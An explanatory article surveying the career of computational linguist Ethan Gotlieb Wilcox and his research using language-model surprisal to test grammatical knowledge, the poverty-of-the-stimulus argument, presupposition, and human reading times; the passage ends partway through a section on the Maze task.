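# The career and research of Ethan Gotlieb Wilcox

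## Education, posts and collaborators

Ethan Gotlieb Wilcox is an Assistant Professor of Computational Linguistics at Georgetown University in Washington, D.C. He works in psycholinguistics, the experimental study of how people learn, understand and produce language. Much of his work examines what language models, the technology behind chatbots, can and cannot show about these processes. According to his Georgetown faculty biography, *Ethan Wilcox*, his research questions include which features of human learning let people pick up a language so quickly and which aspects of language processing are the same across languages.

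### Some basic ideas

A language model assigns probabilities to strings of words, usually by predicting each word from the ones before it. Given "The children went outside to", a good model assigns a high probability to "play" and a very low one to "therefore". Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it gives higher probabilities to the words that actually came next in a large body of text. Developers don't usually supply any rules of grammar.

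Surprisal turns those probabilities into a measure of how unexpected a word is. It is the negative logarithm of the word's probability in its context:

surprisal(word) = −log₂ p(word | the words before it)

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A word that the model was certain of has a surprisal of 0 bits, and each halving of the probability adds one bit, so a word with probability 1/2 has 1 bit and a word with probability 1/8 has 3. Psycholinguists care about surprisal because of the hypothesis that words with higher surprisal are harder to process. John Hale put this hypothesis forward in 2001, and Roger Levy developed it later that decade.

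Researchers can also use surprisal to test a model's grammar without asking it questions. They compare a minimal pair, two sentences that differ only in the point under test, one grammatical and one not. One example is "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and the same sentence with "is". If a model gives "are" a probability of 1/4 after "The keys to the cabinet" and "is" a probability of 1/32, the surprisals are 2 bits and 5 bits. The grammatical verb's surprisal is 3 bits lower, even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. One such pair is weak evidence, since the model may give "are" a higher probability regardless of the subject. Many pairs, with the singular and plural versions balanced, are better evidence.

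Wilcox's work on grammar bears on an old argument about innateness, known as the poverty of the stimulus. Noam Chomsky argued that children come to know rules that they hear too little evidence to learn, and concluded that innate, language-specific knowledge must fill the gap. The standard example is the English yes/no question. A child might guess that a question is formed by moving the first "is" to the front. This works for short sentences like "The dog is hungry", but it turns "The dog that is barking is hungry" into "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Children hardly ever make this mistake, even though, in Chomsky's view, they rarely hear the sentences that would correct the wrong guess.

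A language model is an interesting test case because its designers don't usually build in such knowledge on purpose. If it learns the rule from text, then the text held enough evidence for at least one kind of learner. That weakens one premise of the argument by showing that learning from the data is possible. It doesn't show how children learn the rule, since models are a different kind of learner and most are trained on vastly more language than any child hears.

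### Stanford, Moscow and New York

Wilcox studied at Stanford from 2011 to 2015 and took a degree in both Symbolic Systems (an interdisciplinary programme on minds and computers) and Slavic Languages and Literatures. His honors thesis, "Revolutionary Linguistics", was a history of the ideology of the Soviet movement for Esperanto, the constructed international language, from 1917 to 1938. It won the prize for best honors thesis from Stanford's division of languages and literatures.

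He then spent a year as a translator and editor, partly for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in Moscow and partly freelance. He and Mikhail Lion translated Russian political commentary, including an article by Alexander Baunov that appeared in *Foreign Affairs* in 2017. They also translated Evgeny Schwartz's play *The Snow Queen*, which a Seattle theatre produced. From October 2016 to August 2017 he worked as a computational linguist at Transcendent Endeavors, a New York company. He started his doctorate the next month.

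### Harvard and MIT

Wilcox did his PhD in linguistics at Harvard from September 2017 to May 2022, and also worked at MIT during that time. In his third year, he wrote on his web page that his primary interest was what neural network language models learn about syntactic structure. He listed affiliations with the Meaning and Modality Laboratory at Harvard and the Computational Psycholinguistics Laboratory at MIT. In the spring term of 2020, he was a teaching assistant for statistical methods at Harvard and for computational psycholinguistics at MIT.

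Roger Levy runs the MIT laboratory. According to MIT's *Roger Levy*, he founded the world's first Computational Psycholinguistics Laboratory at the University of California, San Diego, and moved to MIT in 2016, a year before Wilcox reached Harvard. Levy co-authored fifteen of the sixteen conference papers from 2018 to 2022 listed in Wilcox's 2024 CV. The other was with Benjamin Spector, discussed below. The dissertation's title does not reflect most of what Wilcox published as a student.

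Wilcox's work on models and his work on meaning were not strictly divided between the two sides of Cambridge. Harvard's Mind Brain Behavior Initiative funded some of the early work on models through a student grant to Wilcox in May 2018, for a project called "Can neural nets learn linguistic dependencies?" Levy co-wrote papers on presupposition as well as on neural networks.

Levy's main contribution was the link between probability and human language processing. Richard Futrell, now at the University of California, Irvine, was the other regular co-author of the early papers. He was the first of six authors, and Wilcox the second, on the 2019 paper "Neural language models as psycholinguistic subjects". The paper treats a neural network as a participant in an experiment, showing it carefully built sentences and recording its surprisal where one would record a person's reaction. Wilcox led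 related work with Levy and Futrell on filler–gap dependencies, the link between a word such as "what" and the empty position later in the sentence where it is understood.

Wilcox also worked with three more people from Levy's circle, Jennifer Hu, Jon Gauthier and Peng Qian. Hu led a 2020 paper comparing many models on many grammatical tests, with Wilcox fourth of five authors. Gauthier led the paper on SyntaxGym, also in 2020, with Wilcox third of five. SyntaxGym is an online platform that other researchers can use to run such tests. Qian worked on both papers and was second author to Wilcox on two others about structural supervision, in which a network learns from the grammatical structure of sentences as well as from their words. In 2020 the same group, with Wilcox as lead author, also began comparing models' surprisal with people's reading behavior.

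### When can a speaker presuppose something new?

The dissertation is about presupposition, not neural networks. A presupposition is the part of a sentence's meaning that the speaker treats as background. "Lee read *War and Peace* again" asserts that Lee read the book and presupposes that she had read it before. The presupposition survives negation, so "Lee didn't read *War and Peace* again" still suggests an earlier reading. Linguists call the word that introduces the presupposition, here "again", a presupposition trigger. There are many different kinds of triggers, including "the", "too", and verbs such as "stop".

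The listener normally already knows the background, but not always. In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, an instructor arrives late on the first day of class and apologizes because "the car that I rented" broke down. The students didn't know there was a rented car, but instead of objecting, they quietly add it to what they take for granted. The philosopher David Lewis called this repair accommodation.

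Other presupposition triggers do not introduce new information as easily. For example, "Lee came to the party too" is an odd way to open a conversation, even though its presupposition, that somebody else came to the party, is very easy to believe. Plausibility therefore cannot fully explain when a speaker can presuppose something the listener does not yet know. Wilcox (2022), in *Informative Presupposition & Accommodation*, calls this question the "Novelty Problem" and makes it the main focus of the thesis.

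To answer it, he first needed to know which triggers behave like "the" and which like "too". He ran two online comprehension studies on thirteen English triggers, at the time the largest comparison of its kind. He measured what linguists call a contextual felicity constraint. A trigger has a strong constraint if it sounds wrong whenever the context fails to establish its presupposition, and a weak one if people accept it anyway. In *Using Presuppositions to Convey Novel Information*, a talk at Harvard in November 2021, Wilcox reported that the triggers formed a gradient rather than two distinct classes, with the strongest constraints on additive particles (such as "too") and iterative ones (such as "again"). He argued that no earlier proposal accounted for the full pattern. He had published on the question that year with Levy and the Harvard linguist Kathryn Davidson.

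The thesis also offers an explanation for the ranking. Wilcox proposes that with "too", the listener successfully accommodates the presupposition, meaning they add the missing background, and the problem arises afterwards. The updated context contradicts something else the sentence conveys through its information structure (roughly, the way it divides what is given from what is new). The more obvious explanation is that accommodation fails because the listener cannot or will not add the background. Wilcox named his proposal the Maximality/Accommodation Clash and tested it in two further experiments. The results supported both of its assumptions, that triggers place demands on the context and that information structure changes how acceptable they are. However, the same results would presumably also support a rival account that made the same two assumptions.

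Harvard's catalogue record for Wilcox's dissertation names no adviser. Gennaro Chierchia, a semanticist at Harvard, includes Wilcox in a long list on the *Students* page of his website, and Wilcox names Davidson and Levy among the referees on his CV, but neither fact establishes who supervised the dissertation.

A third strand of work on meaning began in the summer of 2018, when Wilcox was a visiting student in cognitive science at the Ecole Normale Supérieure in Paris. He later wrote two papers with Spector. Alexandre Cremers led the second, from 2023, and Wilcox was the second of its three authors. Both papers concern exhaustivity, the tendency to interpret "Mary came" as "only Mary came". They use the Rational Speech Act framework, a family of mathematical models in which speaker and listener reason about each other's choices, to study how far the listener's prior beliefs should change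 the interpretation. The difficult case is a listener who is already sure that Mary never goes anywhere alone, because that belief conflicts with "only Mary came".

### Zürich

Wilcox defended the thesis on May 4, 2022, as Harvard University's *Thesis Defense* (2022) records. That September he became an ETH Postdoctoral Fellow in the computer science department of ETH Zürich, with a project on evaluating large language models against human psycholinguistic data. (His CV also gives January 2021 as the start of the fellowship grant, which sits oddly with a doctorate that ended in 2022. The employment date is the likelier one.)

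Wilcox's collaborators changed abruptly. Ryan Cotterell co-authored six of the seven conference papers from 2023 on Wilcox's CV, and Levy co-authored none. Cotterell's research group at ETH works on the mathematics of language models, and information theory, the branch of mathematics that surprisal comes from, became much more prominent in Wilcox's work. Wilcox was third author on two papers led by Tiago Pimentel, one on why words have the lengths they do and one on how readers' expectations about a coming word affect their reading times. Clara Meister, a co-author of both, led a paper on the methods that models use to choose words when they generate text, with Wilcox as fourth author.

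Levy continued to collaborate with Wilcox. They worked with Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell to test surprisal theory on readers of eleven languages, in a 2023 journal article with Wilcox as lead author. The article is the clearest example of collaboration between the MIT and Zürich groups.

Wilcox also won his main prizes while in Zürich. Two of his papers received Outstanding Paper Awards at the 2023 Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing, one of the field's largest meetings. He was first of four authors on one, about whether better language models also predict human reading better, and third of five on the other, Pimentel's paper about word lengths. He also supervised two master's theses. Cui Ding, at the University of Zürich, developed a way to measure reading by tracking a computer mouse, and the thesis won a prize there. Lukas Wolf, at ETH, studied what prosody,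 the rhythm and melody of speech, adds to the text.

In 2023 Wilcox joined the organizing committee of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on about as much language as a child hears. He coordinated publicity and peer review for more than thirty submissions. Alex Warstadt was lead author of the report on the results, and Wilcox was fourth of eleven authors. Warstadt had earlier led the work on BLiMP, a large collection of English minimal pairs, so he had experience building tests that many teams could share. Another author, Tal Linzen, directs the Computation and Psycholinguistics Lab at New York University and has long studied what networks learn about syntax. Wilcox had spoken to Linzen's lab in February 2019.

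### Georgetown and PICoL

Wilcox started his post at Georgetown in August 2024. As of autumn 2026, he is still an Assistant Professor in the linguistics department, according to GUCL, the university's network of researchers on language and computation. In August 2026, GUCL announced a feature in *MIT Technology Review* on his research into AI and language acquisition.

His laboratory, the Psycholinguistics, Information, and Computation Lab (PICoL, pronounced "pickle"), opened in the fall of 2024. Its stated mission was to understand the computational mechanisms behind language learning and processing in the human mind, and to use that knowledge to build "robust, safe, and inclusive language technologies". Wilcox had worked on the first of these goals for years, but the second is broader and fits less closely with his own publications.

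A later advertisement for doctoral students to start in fall 2026 said that PICoL's current projects included mathematical models of real-time comprehension, the use of large language models to test theories of language acquisition, studies of how models change during training, and new experimental methods for psycholinguistics. It particularly encouraged people with experimental training to apply, which suggests that Wilcox wants the laboratory to do more than run models.

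The eight students listed on PICoL's *People* page have interests well beyond Wilcox's, and several have since left, according to the GUCL directory.

| Student | Topics | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tatsuya Aoyama | Language acquisition, training dynamics, the inner workings of models | Finished PhD in 2025; went to Meta |
| Lauren Levine | Bridging: how a reader of "a house … the door" infers which door | Finished PhD in 2026; went to MITRE |
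| Xiulin Yang | Language universals, how networks generalize, semantics | PhD student, linguistics |
| Devika Tiwari | Language in the mind and brain, figurative language | PhD student, linguistics |
| Hyun Min | How people and statistical learners predict structure and resolve ambiguity | PhD student, linguistics |
| Wesley Scivetti | Construction Grammar as a tool for understanding models; human-scale training data | PhD student, linguistics |
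| Dan DeGenaro | Multimodal systems, translation for languages with little data | PhD student, computer science |
| Lanni Bu | Computational psycholinguistics, cognitive modeling | Finished master's in 2026; PhD student at Ohio State |

Yang's work is the closest to the old argument about innateness. *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (2026) cites two papers that she led, with Wilcox as last author. A 2025 paper with Aoyama and Yuekun Yao examines across several languages whether models can learn "impossible" languages as well as real ones. A 2026 paper with Arianna Bisazza and Georgetown's Nathan Schneider assesses the poverty of the stimulus argument for neural models. Wilcox gave a talk on that subject at MIT in October 2019, while he was a graduate student.

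The MIT collaboration also continues. The ACL Anthology, the main archive of computational linguistics papers, lists on Wilcox's author page a 2026 journal article by Hu, Wilcox, Siyuan Song, Kyle Mahowald and Levy. In it, they examine what the probability of a sentence can reveal about a model's knowledge of grammar, given that a sentence can be improbable for reasons unrelated to grammar. The answer had largely been taken for granted in the early experiments.

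## Testing what trained models know about grammar

Wilcox and his colleagues at Harvard and MIT tested language models much as psycholinguists test people, but measured surprisal instead of a person's reaction. They did not ask the models which sentences were grammatical, because a model could fail that question just by not knowing what "grammatical" means.

Wilcox, Futrell and Levy applied the method most fully in *Using Computational Models to Test Syntactic Learnability* (2021). *Linguistic Inquiry* published it online in 2022 and in an issue in 2024. The paper grew out of a 2018 workshop paper, *What do RNN Language Models Learn about Filler-Gap Dependencies?*, which Wilcox wrote with Levy, Takashi Morita and Futrell. Both papers concern filler–gap dependencies because many linguists consider the limits on them a good candidate for innate knowledge.

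### Four sentences about a lion

The verb "devour" needs an object. In "I know what the lion devoured yesterday", the object is "what" (the filler), and its usual place after the verb is empty (the gap). A sentence with only a filler or only a gap is ungrammatical.

| | Gap | No gap |
|---|---|---|
| Filler | I know what the lion devoured yesterday. | I know what the lion devoured the gazelle yesterday. (ungrammatical) |
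| No filler | I know that the lion devoured yesterday. (ungrammatical) | I know that the lion devoured the gazelle yesterday. |

The researchers measured surprisal at the point where it becomes clear whether the sentence has a gap. This is "yesterday" and the full stop in the sentences with a gap, and "the gazelle" in the other two. They then compared the surprisal of the same words after "what" and after "that". After "what", a model that has learned the dependency should assign lower surprisal to "yesterday" and higher surprisal to "the gazelle". Each comparison uses identical words, so their length and overall frequency don't affect the difference.

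An appendix to the paper explains why this difference measures the dependency. After "devoured", "yesterday" is very unlikely unless there is a gap. If there is a gap, "yesterday" should be about equally likely whichever word came earlier. This leaves only the probability of the gap itself:

p(yesterday | what …) / p(yesterday | that …) ≈ p(gap | what …) / p(gap | that …)

The difference in surprisal is the logarithm of this ratio. For gaps in subject position, the filler lowered surprisal by about 4 bits, so the words after the gap were about 2⁴ = 16 times as probable with a filler as without one. The effect on filled positions such as "the gazelle" was smaller, which makes sense because "I know what the lion devoured the gazelle" can still become a good sentence if the next word is "with".

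The team tested five models.

| Model | Type | Training text | Rough human equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gram | Counts of short word sequences | British National Corpus | Baseline only |
| GRNN | Recurrent network | 90 million tokens of Wikipedia | 8 years |
| JRNN | Recurrent network | One Billion Word Benchmark (newswire) | 80 years |
| GPT-2 | Transformer | About 8 billion tokens of web text | 10 lifetimes |
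| GPT-3 | Transformer | About 114 billion words | 100 lifetimes |

A recurrent network reads a sentence one piece at a time and updates a running memory. A transformer, the design behind current chatbots, connects each piece directly to the earlier ones. The human equivalents assume that a child hears 30,000 words a day. All five models are now old, and even GPT-3 is far weaker than 2026 models. For questions about children, though, GRNN is the most interesting because its training set is small.

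All four neural networks learned the basic dependency, but the 5-gram model, which uses only the previous four words, did not. The networks also linked fillers to gaps across up to five layers of embedded clauses. "I know who the footman believed the countess offended" has two layers. The researchers found only nine sentences with four layers in a collection of about 100,000 from the speech around children. The effect weakened with more layers, and GPT-3 did worst on this test.

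### Islands

Gaps can be far from their fillers, but some parts of a sentence do not allow gaps. The linguist John Ross described these parts in 1967 and named them islands. A clause beginning with "after" is an island, so "I know what the patron got mad after the librarian placed on the shelf" is ungrammatical, even though "I know what the librarian placed on the shelf" is fine.

The researchers measured the effect of the filler both in ordinary sentences like the librarian one and inside an island. If a model has learned the constraint, "what" should make little or no difference to the probability of a gap inside the island.

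A smaller effect could also occur because the network loses all information from before a complicated clause. The team tested this with a control from a follow-up study, *What Syntactic Structures block Dependencies in RNN Language Models?* (2019). After "The actress thinks they insulted", the networks gave "her performance" a higher probability than "his performance". If islands blocked all information, this preference should shrink in "The actress got mad after they insulted". It did not shrink there or in four other island types, so the networks were still using information from outside these islands, but not to predict gaps. The team could not build a matching control for left-branch islands.

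Seven island types and four neural networks make 28 tests. In 24 of them, the filler's effect was significantly smaller inside the island, by between 2.6 and 9.3 bits. The four failures were:

- GPT-2 on left-branch islands, as in "I know how expensive you bought a car".
- GPT-2 and GRNN on sentential-subject islands, as in "I know who for the seniors to defeat will be trivial".
- GRNN on subject islands, as in "I know who the painting by fetched a high price".

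GPT-2's result on left-branch islands was in the right direction but not significant. GRNN failed on subject islands partly because the filler had only a weak effect in the matching ordinary sentences. Wilcox and colleagues concluded that the amount of training data made little difference to the overall pattern. This seems slightly overstated, since GRNN, whose training set was comparable in size to a child's language input, had two of the four failures.

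### The argument about innateness

The result counts against the poverty of the stimulus argument only if the networks have no built-in bias toward language. Wilcox and his co-authors argued that the networks have almost none, since the same designs can model handwriting or the stock market, and training starts from random numbers. They called their result a "strong refutation" of the argument as it applies to the structures they tested.

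They did not claim that children learn islands in the same way, that the networks know which sentences are ungrammatical, or that they had refuted nativism, the view that people have innate knowledge specific to language. Similar islands appear in many unrelated languages, and innate constraints might still best explain why. They expected the strongest future arguments on either side to come from comparing languages.

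How neutral the networks are is still debatable. Engineers have spent decades choosing designs that work well on language, so they could have unintentionally introduced a bias that helps with grammar. Newer evidence also counts against the result for small training sets. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026), on which Wilcox is last author, reviews earlier work, including a stricter test in which models trained on 10 to 100 million words did not learn two of the island types.

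### SyntaxGym and structural supervision

The same method works for other parts of grammar. In *Learning Syntactic Structures from String Input*, Wilcox, Gauthier and colleagues took all their tests from the SyntaxGym platform. A typical test has 20 to 40 sets of sentences, with four versions of each and two predictions about which version should have the higher surprisal. For example, "As the doctor studied the book" needs a second clause, so a full stop after "book" should be more surprising than it would be without "As". GPT-2 got this right in 95.7% of cases. It scored 85.7% on sentences such as "The painting that the artist who lived long ago painted deteriorated", where it had to match each noun with the right verb.

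Wilcox's two papers with Qian on structural supervision found that a network learns more about grammar, including dependencies between distant words, when its training text also marks the phrases in each sentence. Unlike the island study's results, these don't count against innateness, because a network given phrase structure by its trainers is no longer a neutral learner. They do suggest what kind of bias would help a learner with little data.

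### Two gaps for one filler

In *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) replied directly to the island paper. They accepted that the models succeed in simple cases but argued that knowing about islands includes knowing the exceptions.

One exception is the parasitic gap. "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy you soon" is bad because it has a gap after "talking to", inside the subject, which is an island. Removing "you" creates a second gap and makes the sentence acceptable: "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy soon". Across-the-board movement is similar. "I know who John met recently and is going to annoy soon" is acceptable because both halves of the coordination have a gap.

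Lan and his co-authors tested seven models on thousands of such sentences in two ways. A model passes the direct test if it gives "soon" a higher probability than "you" after "is going to annoy". GPT-3 passed on 40.9% of the parasitic gap items and 71.6% of the across-the-board items. No other model scored above 18.1% on the parasitic gap items or 30.1% on the across-the-board items.

These very low scores are hard to interpret because the direct test compares two different words, and "you" is so common that a model might prefer it regardless of the grammar. The other test avoids this problem by using all four sentences, as Wilcox had done, and measuring whether the filler increases the preference for a gap. Most scores improved, but only GPT-3 and GPT-j, another very large model, did convincingly well. A transformer trained only on Wikipedia, with about eight years' worth of text, scored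 14.4% on parasitic gaps.

Lan and colleagues added 200 simple examples to the Wikipedia text and trained the transformer again to test whether the network was too weak or the text contained too little evidence.

| Test | Original text | With added examples |
|---|---|---|
| Parasitic gaps, direct | 1.3% | 5.3% |
| Parasitic gaps, four sentences | 14.4% | 65.5% |
| Across-the-board, direct | 13.7% | 35.8% |
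| Across-the-board, four sentences | 56.7% | 97.2% |

The network did much better with more examples, so the authors tentatively concluded that the original text didn't contain enough evidence for it to learn the patterns. If children know these patterns after hearing similar amounts of language, something innate must be helping them. But the authors trained the network only once on the enriched text, and they acknowledged that the original text might contain other evidence that a better learner could use. Also, 200 sentences is a tiny addition to 90 million tokens, so the network may have been close to learning the patterns without them.

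The objection to the island paper is stronger. Wilcox and his co-authors had limited their claim to the structures they tested, but a learner that knows the island constraints and not their exceptions has learned only part of the rule. Wilcox's own results support the objection, since *Learning Syntactic Structures from String Input* also reports that GPT-2 falls short on parasitic gaps.

Pistotti, Brown and Witbrock (2025), in *Evaluating The Impact of Stimulus Quality in Investigations of LLM Language Performance*, blamed the test sentences. "John's talking to" can mean "John is talking to", which spoils the intended structure. Removing the ambiguous items raised GPT-2's score on the direct test only from 5.6% to 7.0%. The researchers then used the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro to write new items such as "I know who the story about is likely to amuse soon". On these, GPT-2 scored 60% on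 the direct test, and its score on the four-sentence test was 80%, compared with 69% on the original items.

That is an impressive jump, but there were only ten new items. They also compare "soon" with a name such as "Anna" instead of with "you", which alone could explain some of the improvement on the direct test. Even a perfect score would not refute the argument about children, because GPT-2 was trained on far more language than any child encounters.

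Larger models do seem to have learned the pattern. *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4's ratings of English sentences with parasitic gaps matched the expected judgments almost perfectly. The open question is whether models can learn the pattern from the amount of data a child gets.

### One rule or several?

Like questions, clefts ("It is these snacks that Mary bought") and topicalized sentences ("These snacks, Mary bought") have fillers and gaps, and the same islands apply. Linguists usually explain this with a single underlying rule. A model could instead learn each construction separately, but it would then need enough examples of each.

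Howitt, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizations across filler-gap dependencies in neural language models*, tested this with GRNN, the smaller of Wilcox's two recurrent networks. They added 864 cleft examples to its training text and found no systematic improvement on other constructions. The network still failed on topicalization, and it got worse at recognizing islands in sentences like "These snacks are tough to buy". Even adding 864 examples of topicalization did not teach it the full pattern in that construction.

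They also criticized the statistic behind the 24 successes. It combines the results for sentences with and without gaps, so a strong result for one kind can hide a failure for the other. For clefts, the combined statistic indicated that GRNN had learned islands. But in sentences without a gap, the filler's effect was just as large inside islands as outside them, and the grammatical version had higher surprisal than the ungrammatical one.

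This is a good reason to be careful with the count of 24. Wilcox and his co-authors plotted the two halves separately because they knew that combining them could hide something, but their significance tests used the combination. However, Howitt and colleagues' strictest standard, which requires no filler effect at all inside an island, may be too demanding. The 2018 workshop paper had already pointed out that people's expectation of a gap inside an island does not always disappear.

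Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, found more evidence for a shared rule by looking inside the models. They took the part of a model's internal activity that distinguishes a sentence with a filler from one without, and copied it into the model's activity on a sentence with a different construction. If the model then predicts a gap there, it probably processes the two constructions in partly the same way. The transfer worked across seven constructions, much better than in control sentences without a filler-gap dependency, but it was weaker for some constructions and did not seem to extend across clause boundaries.

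Both results could be right. Boguraev and his co-authors used transformers with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while GRNN is a small recurrent network. A shared rule might emerge only in a larger model or with more text, which would do little to support the argument about children.

Some islands block gaps more or less strongly depending on the content of the phrase. Coordinated verb phrases, for example, normally block gaps, but "What did he go to the store and buy?" sounds fine. *Causal Drawbridges* (2026) studies how transformers handle such cases.

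### Is probability a test of grammar at all?

All of these experiments infer grammar from probability. Noam Chomsky argued in 1957 that this cannot work. He claimed that a statistical model would treat "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless" alike because both were so improbable, even though only the first is grammatical.

Modern models assign the two sentences different probabilities. GRNN gives the first a total surprisal of 78 bits and the second 100, which makes the first about four million times as probable. The first sentence is famous, though, and may have been in the training text. For a new pair of the same kind, the difference was only one bit. GRNN also gives "Snails died the old" a higher probability than "The ancient crustaceans expired", because the grammatical sentence has rarer words. Chomsky was right that ranking all sentences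 by probability would not separate the grammatical ones from the ungrammatical ones.

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, an early version of their 2026 journal article, explained why minimal pairs can work anyway. They assume that a speaker starts with a message *m* and usually expresses it grammatically (*g* = 1) but sometimes makes an error (*g* = 0). The probability of a string of words *s* is then a sum over all the ways it could have come about:

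P(*s*) = Σ P(*s* | *m*, *g*) P(*g* | *m*) P(*m*)

To simplify this, they assume that each message has exactly one grammatical form. Errors are rare, happen at a similar rate ε for every message, and usually produce something close to the intended sentence. They also assume that the sentence isn't surrounded by near neighbors with far more probable messages. For a minimal pair with the same message, this gives approximately:

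log P(grammatical) ≈ log P(*m*)

log P(ungrammatical) ≈ log P(*m*) + log ε + a constant

Subtracting one from the other cancels the effect of the shared message and leaves the effect of the error. If the sentences are unrelated, the messages don't cancel, and an improbable message can easily lower a sentence's probability more than a grammatical error does. GPT-2 gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people rarely talk about several moons.

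The authors derived three predictions and tested them on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese, using two models for each language.

1. **The two sentences in a pair should have similar probabilities.** Across pairs, the log-probabilities of the grammatical and ungrammatical versions should rise and fall together, and less closely when the meanings match less well. The results largely confirmed this in both languages.
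2. **Models and people should agree on how big the difference is.** Where people find one sentence much worse than the other, the model's log-probabilities should also be further apart. This held in both languages. The agreement should also weaken when the meanings match less well, which was true in English but not clearly in Chinese, where there were only 213 pairs before filtering.
3. **Probability may separate unpaired sentences poorly.** A randomly chosen grammatical English sentence scored higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time, even after the authors adjusted for length and word frequency. Guessing would give 50%.

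With the third prediction, Hu and colleagues showed that even a model that has learned the grammar may have no probability threshold that separates good sentences from bad. They were replying to Evelina Leivada and her colleagues, who had proposed looking for such a threshold. Leivada and her colleagues had argued that people can judge a sentence without seeing its partner, so a model that knows grammar should be able to as well.

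The same models gave a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in about 80% of the English minimal pairs, which is evidence that they learned some grammar. Their poor separation of grammatical from ungrammatical sentences is not, because a model that knew no grammar would also separate them poorly. The models may have failed on the other 20% of pairs because of gaps in their grammar or because the paired sentences differed too much in meaning.

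## Comparing model predictions with human reading

Wilcox uses surprisal to study human readers as well as to test models' knowledge of grammar. His reading studies test the surprisal theory of Hale (2001) and Levy (2008), which holds that the time a reader takes to process a word grows in proportion to its surprisal. A drop in a word's probability from 1/2 to 1/4 should therefore add as much reading time as a drop from 1/128 to 1/256.

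Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026), in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, set out two reasons why the cost might follow the logarithm. Hale assumed that readers have a grammar and keep track of every sentence structure that fits the words so far. Each new word rules some of these structures out, and its surprisal measures how much it rules out:

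surprisal(word) = −log₂ (probability of the structures that still fit / probability of those that fitted before the word)

Levy showed that surprisal also equals the size of the change in the reader's beliefs about the sentence, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. His version doesn't depend on a particular grammar, so researchers can use it with models that have no explicit grammar.

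Psychologists can't observe how probable a reader finds each possible next word, so they traditionally estimated it by asking people to continue a sentence fragment and counting the answers. This works badly for unlikely words. On a logarithmic scale, the difference between probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.0099 is as large as the difference between 0.01 and 0.99, but no experiment of normal size can measure the first difference reliably. A language model gives a probability for every word, however unlikely.

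To test the theory, researchers fit two statistical models to the same reading times. The baseline model predicts each word's reading time from its length and frequency. The other also uses surprisal. The researchers then compare how well the two predict reading times that they left out of the fitting:

Δ = average of [log f(time | length, frequency, surprisal) − log f(time | length, frequency)]

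Here *f* is the probability density that the statistical model assigns to the observed time. The baseline includes length and frequency because long words tend to be rare and hard to predict, so an effect of length could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of surprisal. The gain in log-likelihood, Δ, is the language model's predictive power. If Δ is positive, surprisal improves the prediction beyond what length and frequency provide.

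### Eleven languages

Most tests of the theory had used English speakers reading English. In *Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages*, Wilcox, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) used eye-tracking recordings from five language families: seven Indo-European languages, plus Finnish, Hebrew, Korean and Turkish. Between 29 and 54 native speakers of each language read twelve simple Wikipedia-style articles, which teams of translators had matched for content. The main measure was gaze duration, the total time the eyes rest on a word before they first leave it.

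The surprisal values came mainly from mGPT, a multilingual transformer trained on slightly under 100 billion words. The researchers also trained two smaller models for each language, one on all the Wikipedia text in their dataset and one on about 30 million tokens. Because a difficult word can also slow the reader on the next one, the regressions included the length, frequency and surprisal of the two previous words.

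With mGPT, surprisal significantly improved the prediction of gaze duration in all eleven languages. The gain in log-likelihood was small, between 0.012 and 0.040 per word. Assuming natural logarithms, the observed times became roughly 1% to 4% more probable on average. Each additional bit of surprisal was associated with about 2 to 4 milliseconds of extra reading time. A word with probability 1/256 should therefore take 10 to 20 milliseconds longer to read than an equally long and frequent word with probability 1/8. The previous word's surprisal added at most 2 milliseconds per bit.

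The team also tested whether the relationship is a straight line, which earlier studies had disagreed about. They fitted curves that could bend freely and compared them with straight lines on held-out data. The curves came out nearly straight and predicted no better in any language. This is good evidence for a straight line, although it can't rule out a slight bend. In one of the earlier studies that found a bend, it was clearest with GPT-3, a stronger model than mGPT.

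The evidence was weaker for a third prediction, that readers slow down in advance when they expect the next word to be difficult. To test it, the team added contextual entropy, the average surprisal of all the words that could come next. This improved the mGPT predictions for gaze duration in eight languages, but significantly in only three. The effect was significant when the researchers combined the languages, but their statement that every prediction held in every language is too strong for entropy.

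They also couldn't explain why surprisal predicted reading so much better in some languages than in others. It did well in Italian and poorly in Spanish, although the two are closely related, and the pattern was similar when the models were trained on the same amount of text in every language. All eleven languages have long written traditions and plenty of text, so the results provide little evidence about most of the world's languages.

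### Ungrammatical words in the Maze task

In *A Targeted Assessment of Incremental Processing in Neural Language Models and Humans* (2021), Wilcox, Vani and Levy tested how people process ungrammatical sentences, which are rare in Wikipedia-style articles. They used the Maze task, in which a person builds a sentence by repeatedly choosing between two words. The time taken to choose the right word shows how difficult it was to process.

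The wrong word in each pair usually doesn't fit the grammar, but participants can't use that to choose when the right word is ungrammatical too. At those points the researchers paired the right word with a made-up one, and participants had to pick the real English word. About a quarter of the other choices also used made-up words, so that these didn't appear only at the critical points. Thirty people responded to each item.

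The sentences came from sixteen sets of tests like those on SyntaxGym. When scored only on which version of a sentence was harder, people and models did about equally well. In thirteen of the sixteen sets, people read the expected version faster more often than chance would predict.

The models did not accurately predict the size of the difference. For each model, the researchers estimated how many milliseconds people slow down per bit of surprisal in this task, then used that estimate to convert the model's surprisal differences into predicted slowdowns. Wilcox's lecture *Going Beyond "Humanlike"* gives the figures for subject–verb agreement. After "The authors that liked the senator", people took about 100 milliseconds longer to choose "is" than "are", while the model predicted a slowdown of about 12 milliseconds.

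The 2021 paper gives the averages over all sixteen sets. RNNG is a recurrent network trained with structural supervision.

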